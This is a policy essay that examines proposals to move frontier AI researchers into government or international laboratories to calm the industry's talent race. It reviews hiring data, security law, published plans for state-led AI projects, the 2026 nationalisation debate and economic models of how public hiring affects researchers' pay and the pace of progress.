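# Employing frontier AI researchers in government and national laboratories to slow the race for talent

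## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would move frontier AI researchers, meaning those able to help design or train the most capable models, from competing companies into public institutions. The institution might be a national laboratory, a single government-led project, or an international centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Most of these researchers work for a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Supporters hope that after such a move the companies would bid less fiercely for the same people, and that dangerous know-how would spread more slowly because the people who have it would work under public rules.

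### Why companies compete for so few people

Training a frontier model uses an enormous amount of computing power, and a poor early decision about its design or data can waste months of it. Companies therefore pay heavily for people who have already made these decisions well at that scale. Gulf Times' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent* attributes the bidding to a belief that a very small number of researchers can determine whether a model succeeds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in 2023 that the best were worth 10,000 times an average engineer, and although nobody can measure this, companies hire as if he were roughly right.

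The same researchers keep moving between the same firms. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes one month in which Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Soon afterwards, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Euronews (2026) reports that Meta had also tried hard to recruit from that start-up.

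Employment records show a similar pattern in the wider AI workforce. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced job moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of hiring firms took 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employer in 2010 and 73% in 2022. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed at about 83%. Leading firms also have good reason to keep bidding for AI workers, because they may lose their position. In the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the AI hiring network dropped out of that group from one year to the next, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers.

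These figures need care because they stop in 2022 and count anyone whose job title or description contains an AI keyword. In these data, Walmart and JPMorgan Chase both rank among the ten most central American firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which uses a similar keyword method, finds about 1.2 million such workers in US records. The proposal concerns a far smaller group. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI study of how the US government could call up AI experts in a crisis, puts the number of people working on safety and security at the frontier companies in the hundreds.

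### How know-how moves, and how that could hasten AI

Much of what a researcher knows is not in papers or code, such as which experiments failed, what a training run looks like just before it goes wrong, and which of a dozen published tricks matters at scale. This knowledge moves with the researcher. Economists call a firm's gaining knowledge this way "learning by hiring", and Li and colleagues found possible evidence of it in company valuations. A firm that rose by one standard deviation on their measure of network position was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after they controlled for the size of its AI workforce. That fits the idea that recruits bring something besides their own labor, though investors may just like firms that attract talent.

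Know-how can leak before anyone changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Axios reports that Apple alleges OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring.

The claim that competition for talent speeds up AI development rests more on reasoning than on measurement. If a company spends a year learning how to make a new training method work, and a rival then hires the person who led the effort, the rival may catch up in weeks. The first company's lead shrinks, leaving it less time to test a model before release. Every company can foresee this, so each has a reason to use what it knows quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out an argument for a joint project of allied governments that starts from this kind of pressure, since companies both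 suffer from race dynamics and add to them. Hiring can also speed up development directly. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

The proposal might also help AI companies work faster. Departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, as Axios points out, and companies pay repeatedly to hire from the same small group of researchers. If public hiring calmed the market, the companies' remaining teams might become more stable. The proposal also assumes that the supply of researchers will continue to limit AI progress. Some researchers already expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of improving models, and a government that hired them after that point would get much less for its money.

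### Four terms from US security law

Governments classify their information according to the harm its disclosure would do. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's method for training a model is ordinarily a trade secret and falls outside it, even if the method is dangerous.

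A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. Investigators first look into the applicant's past and interview relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Only US citizens are eligible, although the government can grant foreigners limited access by other means.

Compartmentalisation limits each person to the information their task requires, so a clearance alone does not give access to any file. Some intelligence material, known as sensitive compartmented information, also requires a separate approval.

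A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, and the employer may need a licence for it. Letting a foreign colleague read controlled source code can count as a deemed export. The rule binds private companies as well as public laboratories, and it can apply to unclassified technology.

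### Five ways to put a researcher in public service

"Working for the government" covers several quite different arrangements. The details below are American except for the intergovernmental case.

| Form | Who employs the researcher | Who sets the pay | Which security rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service post | A government agency | The government, through a pay scale with a ceiling | Federal ethics rules, plus a clearance for classified work |
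| Contractor-run national laboratory | The contractor that runs the laboratory | The contractor, within its government contract | Controls set by the sponsoring agency, plus a clearance for classified work |
| Intergovernmental organisation | The organisation itself | The member states, through its governing body | Rules that the member states agree among themselves |
| Temporary secondment | Usually the lending institution | The lender and the agency, by negotiation | Broadly those for the agency's own staff |
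| Absorption of a whole company | The state, or the company under state direction | Whichever of the two is the employer | Whatever the state project imposes |

A civil service post gives the government the most direct authority over the researcher and the least room to bargain. Most such posts fall under the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One of these routes lets agencies bring in outside experts and consultants from any company, but the law bars them from doing work that the agency's regular employees do. Federal conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle, because many of these researchers hold shares in AI companies.

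National laboratories came out of an earlier attempt to get round such limits. During the Second World War, officials thought the government was too inflexible to recruit scientists, so they had contractors run the new research centres. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring still do not apply there (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, including Los Alamos, which is run by Triad National Security (NLDC 2021). The government sets the research objectives and security controls, while the contractor handles daily operations (DOE Office of Science, *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*).

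This form has two drawbacks, though it seems a natural fit for the proposal. First, staff at contractor-run laboratories may consult for industry and take part in start-ups based on the laboratory's technology, according to Jefferson Lab, itself one of the 17. That freedom helps to attract people, but it also lets them take what they know to companies. Second, before an agency founds a centre of this type, it is legally required to establish that neither the government nor the private sector can meet the need as effectively. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so an agency could hardly claim that they lack the ability. It would have to define the need as something that companies do not supply, such as secure custody of dangerous methods.

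An intergovernmental organisation employs its own staff and answers jointly to its member states. It can recruit across borders without requiring citizenship of one country, which matters in a field with so many foreign-born researchers. However, no single government controls access to information, and a member state with strict secrecy laws may refuse to share its most sensitive material.

Secondment is the lightest arrangement. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an outside institution can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, with one possible extension of up to two more. The parties can split the salary however they like, and the lender can keep paying all of it. The Act's major limitation for this proposal is that for-profit companies cannot lend employees, so Google could not second an engineer the way a university can second a professor. Even if Congress changed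 that rule, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests it consider, the researcher would remain the lender's employee and could be recalled at any time. A company that got its employee back after two years in a government laboratory would lose little and might benefit from what the employee learned there.

Absorption would bring in whole teams at once. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into government agencies, which would presumably make their staff public employees. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, outlines an approach that would not change who owns the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial mobilisation, the president might compel companies to accept government contracts and might control the supply of computing power so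 that no one outside the state project could train a frontier model. Researchers could then work to the government's orders while keeping their old employer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether using the Act this way is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

### Three tests

Whatever its form, the arrangement has to do three things at once. First, it must recruit enough of the people whom companies regard as decisive, and keep them longer than the companies tend to. Recruiting competent researchers whom no frontier company was trying to hire would not slow the race for talent.

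The second aim is to contain know-how. When a researcher leaves for a public job, the company keeps the code, and former colleagues still know most of what the researcher knew. Public employment could, however, prevent later spread through another job move, a paper or a theft. The aim is met if know-how reaches other companies, other countries or the public more slowly than if the researcher had stayed in the market.

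The third is continued research. A state could keep know-how from spreading quite well by paying researchers to do nothing, but it would lose their work on making AI safe and defending against its misuse, and the best researchers would probably leave. So they need enough computing power to work at a useful pace, and enough contact with colleagues to catch each other's mistakes.

These aims conflict when the laboratory decides what to publish. Suppose a researcher at a national laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. If the laboratory lets her publish, her reputation grows, others will want to join her, and outside experts can check the result and build on it. But every AI company can also use the method within weeks. If the laboratory forbids publication, the method stays secret for longer, but she has no publication from two years' work, and future candidates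 will hear about that before they sign. The laboratory could publish her safety findings and withhold the training method, but someone has to decide which is which, and a single result in AI research is often both.

### What evidence there is

No government has yet tried the full proposal, so the evidence concerns only parts of it. This evidence includes written plans for state-led projects, economic models of a public employer entering a market for scarce scientists, and wartime and post-war cases in which states gathered scientists together or hired them to keep their knowledge from others. Statistical studies measure how secrecy affects later research. Clearance records, pay data and surveys help show who could join and who would want to, and several governments have founded AI institutes that now have a few years of hiring records. Most of this evidence bears on one or two of the tests,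 and much of it concerns nuclear physics or weapons, where the scarce materials were easier to guard than an idea about training software.

Governments at present are mostly taking stakes in companies rather than employing researchers. The United States has taken shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and President Trump has shown interest in stakes in AI companies too, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls such stakes "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership "hard" nationalisation. It objects to both because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and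 favours small, passive public holdings. The distinction matters a good deal for the talent race, because a government that owns 5% of a company shares in its profits, but the researchers still work for the company and can leave for a rival. Full nationalisation still had support in late October 2026, when the journalist Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

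The Genesis Mission, a US programme, involves institutions closer to those in the proposal. It links the 17 national laboratories with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI to apply AI to science, energy and national security. The Department of Energy says it involves partnerships, working groups and shared computing, but sets out no plan to hire the companies' researchers.

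## Plans for one government-led AI project

The Genesis Mission leaves the companies' researchers where they are. Several plans published since 2023 go much further and would put frontier AI work under one project, led by one government or a group of them. The plans show what their authors, some of whom have worked at AI companies, think it would take to staff such a project, though they cannot show how it would turn out.

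In May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a public-private venture in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international body that alone could develop advanced AI, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, forecast a US government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended starting one in its *2024 Report to Congress*. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year asking more than 100 specialists how the country could secure such a project. Forethought's *An international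 project to develop AGI*, part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), includes a draft treaty.

| Plan | Aim | Who would employ the researchers | Secrecy | What the companies would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI safety (May 2023) | Understand dangerous models early | The companies, in a compulsory joint venture | Riskiest training in isolated government data centres | Keep their low-risk and product work |
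| MAGIC (October 2023) | Slow the race | The consortium | Compartmentalised work, with prison for disclosure | Stop training advanced models |
| The Project (June 2024) | Win the race | Probably the companies, as defence contractors | Extreme vetting and constant monitoring | Merge, more or less voluntarily |
| Commission's AGI programme (November 2024) | Win the race | The companies, under government contracts | Left to the executive branch | Carry on as contractors |
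| America's superintelligence project (April 2025) | Win the race | The companies, in a partnership with the state | Vetting, monitoring and remote sites | Possibly merge, with returns for investors |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (January 2026) | Allow AI development to slow, under US leadership | One or more contracted companies | Very strong information security | Seek approval for the largest training runs |

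Only MAGIC would clearly take researchers off the companies' payrolls. Aschenbrenner says the military might employ them, but he expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defence contractors still compete for engineers. If a government contracted several AI companies and paid for larger training runs, the companies would have more money to bid for the same people, and the talent race could get worse. Contracts would slow the race only if the companies merged or the government picked one of them.

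Cost helps explain why later plans keep private companies involved. In 2023 Hammond estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost no more than $200 million. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, which he called pocket change for the US government. Two years later, Harris and Harris noted that the big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They doubted that the government could pay for a whole project. They proposed letting private investors profit from any models that the project can sell securely, while the government pays for security and oversight.

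### Plans to slow the race

MAGIC depends on its member states outlawing any training run above a set amount of computing. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of a trillion trillion (10^24) operations, and cloud providers would have to block anything larger. GPT-4's training had already used about 20 times that much, according to the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies could still make specialised products, such as systems that read medical scans, but they could not train another frontier model. The consortium's researchers would first try to match existing models using designs they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop building until they had new evidence.

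The consortium's staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and each would see only part of the research. A non-compete clause would keep them out of similar projects for years after they left, evidently because they would take know-how with them. California, where most of the frontier companies are based, voids nearly all such clauses, so the treaty would presumably have to override state law. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds security clearances, closed facilities and an isolated network.

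Most of the slowing, however, would come from the ban. If companies may not train frontier models, they have little reason to pay a fortune for people who know how, whether or not the consortium hires those people. Public employment would still help with containment, because researchers who can use their knowledge lawfully have less reason to move to a country outside the treaty. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments could agree on the ban. Without a ban, the consortium would be one more employer bidding for scarce researchers, with worse working conditions than most.

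They also acknowledge that putting all safety research in one institution could slow it, since many independent groups would probably find answers sooner. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might help, though it would be less secure. Open recruitment would give countries more reason to join, because their scientists could take part, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. They would therefore let many countries join the moratorium but admit few people to the most advanced research.

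Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, had described a similar arrangement in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Under his "island" plan, work on the most powerful systems would take place in a highly secure, isolated facility and would be illegal elsewhere. Longreads (2023) describes the essay as an appeal to AI companies to collaborate instead of competing and to accept some government oversight. By autumn, Hogarth was chairing the British government's taskforce on frontier models.

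Forethought's plan is milder and much more specific. It is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Members would agree not to allow training runs above 10^27 operations without the new organisation's approval, and inspectors would check that an approved model was not being trained to automate AI research. This monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it.

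The draft treaty has no article on staff. Under it, the organisation would contract one or more companies to build AGI, chosen by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not decide alone. Large companies that were not chosen could buy non-voting shares. Their researchers would probably want to move to the winner, which would have the biggest training runs and permission to carry them out. That would concentrate know-how in one firm, and a firm with no serious rival could also pay less. The author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

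### Plans to win the race

The first of the US-China commission's 32 recommendations was a programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reports. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would involve contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would settle the details. Such contracts would in effect pay the companies that already employ the researchers to work faster.

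Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories, would persuade Washington that private companies could not be left in charge. The companies would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. They would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with "reduced freedom to leave". He expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and insisted that this was mainly a prediction. In 2026 US officials got as far as discussing shares in the companies.

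Harris and Harris set three tasks for their project: delay China's progress, protect American research from theft, and only then pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. They would have the Department of Energy supervise the project rather than run it day to day, because most of the energy and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work. Security staff would examine researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications, and inspect their phones and laptops. Harris and Harris accept that these measures slow research and frustrate the researchers.

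Their plan also risks leaks by dismissed researchers, which better vetting would not prevent. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would allow companies to dismiss employees who fail the new background checks. A dismissed researcher would still know the company's algorithmic secrets and would need another job, and Harris and Harris warn that one expert can pass on a secret worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation. They acknowledge that the government would face hard choices about dismissed researchers and say it has legal tools to deal with them, but the published version blacks out the details.

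Hammond's joint venture could spread know-how in a different way. Companies would work together on a plan for building and testing the most powerful models but keep competing in ordinary products. A researcher who learned a rival's training method in the secure facility would still know it when she went back to work at her own company. The work might become safer and harder for foreign spies to steal, even as the leading American companies learned more from each other.

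The same institution can thus serve opposite purposes. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that people were calling for an AI Manhattan Project either to advance the technology or to restrain it. Hammond seems to want some of both. He hoped the venture would prevent an arms race between companies, but he also wanted the government to train models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially. He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project set out to master atomic weapons, not to delay them. Even the plans for winning include some slowing. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might use part of its lead to work on safety, and Harris and Harris want to preserve the option of never building superintelligence. A project's name is less telling than what its staff must do when they cannot show that the next model is safe.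 MAGIC would stop, whereas under the American plans, leaders would weigh the danger against China's progress, and a rival close behind would be a strong reason to continue.

### Whether researchers would come

Most of the plans assume that the project could recruit the researchers it needs. In their one sentence on recruitment, Hausenloy and colleagues say that exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding would attract the best people. Miotti writes that the consortium would hire talented researchers from around the world. Salon (2023) published a proposal for a "San Francisco Project" that would bring "the brightest minds of our generation" to AI safety. These passages describe a fully staffed laboratory but give researchers little reason to leave OpenAI or Google for it. Neither the MAGIC paper nor Forethought's draft treaty mentions a salary.

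Other plans rely on compulsion directed at companies. Hammond would compel firms to take part in the joint venture, and Aschenbrenner expects them to merge under pressure. Engineers at these firms could still resign, and many are rich enough not to need another job. Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" might keep them from resigning, but it would also give people a reason not to join.

Harris and Harris admit that researchers used to life in San Francisco may not want to move somewhere remote and live under surveillance. But they say many of these researchers regard superintelligence as a calling, and the best would probably accept the discomfort "rather than be left behind". This is a guess, although Harris and Harris have spent years talking to staff at the leading companies. It also suits some plans much better than others, because a person who would put up with a guarded compound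 to help build superintelligence has less reason to join a laboratory that might stop building for years. Researchers who are worried about AI could feel just as strongly about safety work, but the MAGIC paper gives no evidence of how many would.

Forethought says that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project. It suggests that sharing control with allies would make them more willing to join and to tolerate tight security, particularly if the president were unpopular with AI researchers. Foreign researchers might also feel uneasy about helping the United States to dominate everyone else. Forethought also imagines allied governments threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects to gain a share of control. Who governs the project, as well as pay, could therefore affect recruitment, and a purely national project would find it harder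 to recruit foreign staff.

### Paying researchers to leave capability work

A more modest approach would leave the companies alone and draw people away from capability work, the research that makes models more powerful. Of these plans, Hammond's comes closest. Part of his network of government data centres would serve as a "jobs program" for interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a model produce its behaviour. He wrote that much of this work needed many people, and that few researchers had full access to large models or enough computing to test them. Schneier on Security suggests, though not as its first choice, that OpenAI and Anthropic could become university research centres if investors gave up on them, which would return to academia many of the professors they had hired away.

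The jobs programme might do useful research without affecting the talent race. Academics and independent researchers would welcome the computing power, so the programme could fill every post without hiring anyone from a frontier company. If it paid enough to attract the companies' staff, the companies could promote or hire replacements. A standing offer might also draw more people into capability work, since that work would qualify them for the payment.

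Moving people into safety research may not keep their ideas out of capability work. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same performance from a smaller, safer model could make the largest models much stronger if someone applied it to them. They would therefore check results thoroughly before sharing them, even with member states. Hammond, by contrast, wants his programme to let outside scientists study large models more freely.

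Automation could also reduce the number of jobs. Hammond discusses an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, or basic processing units, of the much smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour. That low success rate was a fair reason to hire more people in 2023, but it becomes a weaker reason as AI systems get better at research.

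### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of AI brought the subject into mainstream politics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during the dispute that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains, and the proposals that followed support this view.

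Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in early June that the government take half of the large AI companies. On 5 June President Trump said that the public might become "a partner with the companies" and that his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, calls this the strangest political convergence of the year. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that White House officials had been talking to Sam Altman for more than a year about a plan for OpenAI to donate shares, possibly to pay American households a dividend.

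Some of Trump's allies disliked the idea. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed the Sanders bill but joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on AI chiefs who had frightened the public with talk of lost jobs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

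Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the fullest case against state control. He objects to letting officials pick the winners because he thinks the market is a way of finding out what works, as firms try different ideas and customers and investors drop the bad ones. He also fears that state control would harm free speech and America's position against foreign competitors. He argues that the government could pursue its legitimate aims with broad taxes and general regulation, so it doesn't need to own anything.

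People who favour a larger role for the state answer this in different ways. Harris and Harris agree that private incentives have been very good at producing capable AI, but they think the same incentives lead companies to neglect security and control. Ackerman treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction, which no country would leave to a few wealthy owners. Aschenbrenner makes that comparison too, and adds that the state can control the military technology without ending private enterprise, since Boeing built bombers for the government and then used what it learned in the 707 airliner. Schneier on Security doubts that the market will sustain the AI companies.

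Thierer's argument is strongest against the plans for winning, which need rapid discovery but would put officials in charge of it. It is weaker against MAGIC, which is meant to slow progress in capability, although he could fairly point out that the proposal expects safety research to suffer as well. His preferred tools would do little to slow the talent race, because a tax on profits or a general safety rule leaves companies free to bid for each other's staff.

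In theory, the Sanders proposal could affect the bidding for researchers even though they would keep their present employers. A government that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little when one paid a fortune to hire a researcher from the other, and it might use its votes to discourage the practice. The June talks that Deutscher describes were about dividends, and the size of the stakes was still undecided.

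## Models of what public hiring does to a talent race

A public laboratory that wants frontier researchers has to hire them in the same market as everyone else. Economists have studied what happens when a government does this, mostly with engineers and physicists, and there are also simple mathematical models of competing AI teams. These models are better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size, and they cannot be used to estimate how many months a national laboratory would delay the race. Several of the predicted effects are contrary to what the proposal's supporters hope for.

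### One more bidder

In *Heart of Darkness*, David and Hall (2000) built a small model in which a government and private firms compete for the same researchers. In the short run the number of researchers, L, is fixed because training takes years. The government has a research budget, G, and pays the going wage, w, so it employs G/w researchers. The rest work for firms. Each additional researcher adds less value than the last, so firms hire until one more would add no more than the wage.

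If the supply of researchers is fixed, a government that raises its hiring budget can only hire people who would otherwise work for companies, so private employment falls, an effect called crowding out. Each company now has fewer researchers and would gain more from an extra one, so it offers higher pay, and the government laboratory has to match it. Pay rises even for researchers who never considered a public job. With supply fixed, this happens whatever other numbers go into the model.

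Public hiring leaves companies with fewer researchers to compete for, which could raise pay even though the proposal is meant to calm the bidding. The companies might even spend more in total on a smaller staff. Suppose they employ 1,000 frontier researchers and a public laboratory hires 100 of them. If each 1% fall in the companies' headcount raises pay by 1%, pay goes up by 11% and their total wage bill stays the same. If each 1% fall raises pay by 2%, pay goes up by 23%, and the companies spend 11% more on 900 people than they did on 1,000. Frontier companies are probably closer to the second case, because losing a key researcher can leave very expensive computing power badly used.

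Pay would fall only if something else reduced the companies' demand, such as a merger or the MAGIC plan's ban on large training runs. A single employer, which economists call a monopsony, can hold pay down, but it would then risk people moving abroad or leaving the field.

In a second version of the model, some public researchers produce general knowledge that companies can use. This makes company researchers more productive, so companies want them more and pay rises further. A laboratory that published better training methods would therefore raise pay in two ways, by hiring researchers and by making those still at companies more valuable. Public research can also show companies which technologies a government wants. David and Hall give the example of federal research on solar power and methanol fuel in the 1970s, which encouraged companies to do more of their own.

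Over several years, higher pay attracts students and immigrants to the field, so the companies could end up with more researchers than they had before the government started hiring, especially if the public laboratory is small and its results are useful to them. If the government hires in a hurry and later shrinks the laboratory, its former staff and the people who trained in the hope of joining it will look for work elsewhere, which could give the companies a bigger pool to recruit from. Programmes such as Apollo and "Star Wars" caused large swings in scientists' pay as they grew and shrank. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* found serious adjustment problems in the biomedical job market after the budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003 and its growth then slowed.

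### What federal spending did to scientists' pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) provides the best-known evidence that governments bid up scientists' pay. Goolsbee compared federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, from 1968 to 1994. A 10% rise in spending raised pay by about 2.2% in the short run, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The effect weakened over the following years, and David and Hall infer from his results that it was about 1% in the longer run.

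Salaries make up most research spending, so much of the extra money went to paying the same people more for their time. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50% too high. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the Pentagon needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This contrast makes the finding more convincing, since a strong economy would presumably have helped both groups.

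Goolsbee also argued that higher pay crowded out private research. A computer manufacturer with no federal contracts still had to pay more for electrical engineers, so it could afford less research. His inference from wages is reasonable, but a count of the projects that companies gave up would be stronger evidence.

Goolsbee's figure of 2.2% should not be applied to AI. He studied whole professions, and a household survey would include hardly any of the few hundred people whom frontier companies compete for. Much of the federal money went to defence projects, many of them at private contractors, where engineers could still take what they learned to another firm. Frontier AI companies also spend huge sums on computing, so a general increase in public AI funding might raise chip prices more than researchers' pay. A drive to hire a few hundred researchers would raise their pay more than chip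 prices, because nearly all the money would go to salaries, and the effect could be many times larger than the one Goolsbee measured.

More recent work found evidence against crowding out. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Higher wages could explain some of that increase, but productivity also rose, which suggests that the companies did more research. Both findings can be true, because a firm that wins a defence contract may expand its own research while a neighbouring firm without one struggles to afford engineers.

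Moretti and colleagues found that government funding raised private research in the same industry, both in the country that provided it and abroad. Science ministries would welcome this effect, but people who want to slow an AI race should not. It suggests that plans that treat AI companies as defence contractors would probably increase the companies' own research, and might increase private AI research in other countries too.

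David and Hall also consider whether crowding out some research might do good. Firms in a race may each spend heavily to finish slightly ahead, and the winner's gain can be larger than society's. But a government would have to displace only the excessive research, and David and Hall doubt that anyone can identify it well enough. They would rather change the rewards for winning. They mention one pre-emptive effort, in the mid-1990s, when the National Institutes of Health tried doing its own research and patenting after a company began to file patents on gene fragments. That could work because a patent or publication stops others from claiming the same discovery, whereas hiring a researcher doesn't stop another company from making it.

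### How much delay 10% of the researchers would buy

In a toy model, the pace of AI progress is proportional to L^0.4 × K^0.6, where L is the number of researchers at the companies and K is their computing power. The exponents are only illustrative; with these values, 1% more researchers would raise the pace by about 0.4%, and 1% more computing power would raise it by about 0.6%. If a public laboratory hires a tenth of the researchers and gives them work that does not advance AI capabilities, the pace falls to 0.9^0.4, or about 96% of what it was, and a goal that was 24 months away is now 25 months away.

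| What happens after a tenth of the researchers leave | Change in pace | Time to a goal that was 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace nobody | −4.1% | 25.0 months |
| Companies replace half of them with equally good people | −2.0% | 24.5 months |
| Each leaver had done five times as much as a remaining colleague | −16% | 28.6 months |
| Companies replace nobody but add 7.3% more computing power | None | 24.0 months |
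| The public laboratory does frontier work with extra computing power and shares its results | +5.9% | 22.7 months |

A month is a small gain for a programme that would have to outbid the world's richest companies for a tenth of their best people. The second case may also be more realistic than the first, because much of a frontier researcher's skill comes from working on very large training runs, which the companies still have. When a senior person leaves, a deputy takes over and starts learning the same things.

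The result depends most on how much researchers differ in productivity. If the laboratory hired people five times as productive as the colleagues they left behind, the companies would lose more than a third of their research labour and reach the goal four and a half months later. The formula becomes implausible at extreme values. Sam Altman has joked that the best researchers are worth 10,000 times the average, which would lengthen the time to the goal from two years to 33, and nobody expects an AI company to be delayed that much by losing a tenth of its staff. Still, hiring a few exceptional researchers could slow the companies more than hiring hundreds of competent ones.

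In the last row, the laboratory has its own computing power, equal to 10% of what the companies have, and the companies can use everything it finds, so the goal arrives more than a month early. If the government instead took that computing power from the companies, along with the researchers, total progress would not change, because a tenth of the people and a tenth of the machines would do the same tenth of the work in the public laboratory. A public laboratory therefore slows capabilities only if its people work on something else or keep their results to themselves.

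The formula also assumes that more computing power can make up for missing people. If it cannot, because every experiment needs somebody to design it, losing 10% of researchers would slow the companies by the full 10% and add 2.7 months. The formula treats progress as smooth, but a departure at a critical moment could delay a particular model by longer than any of these figures, though such a delay would probably happen only once.

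### Adding a team and merging teams

A delay is useful mainly if companies spend it on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects that choice. Each of n teams gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

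Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its level alone. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

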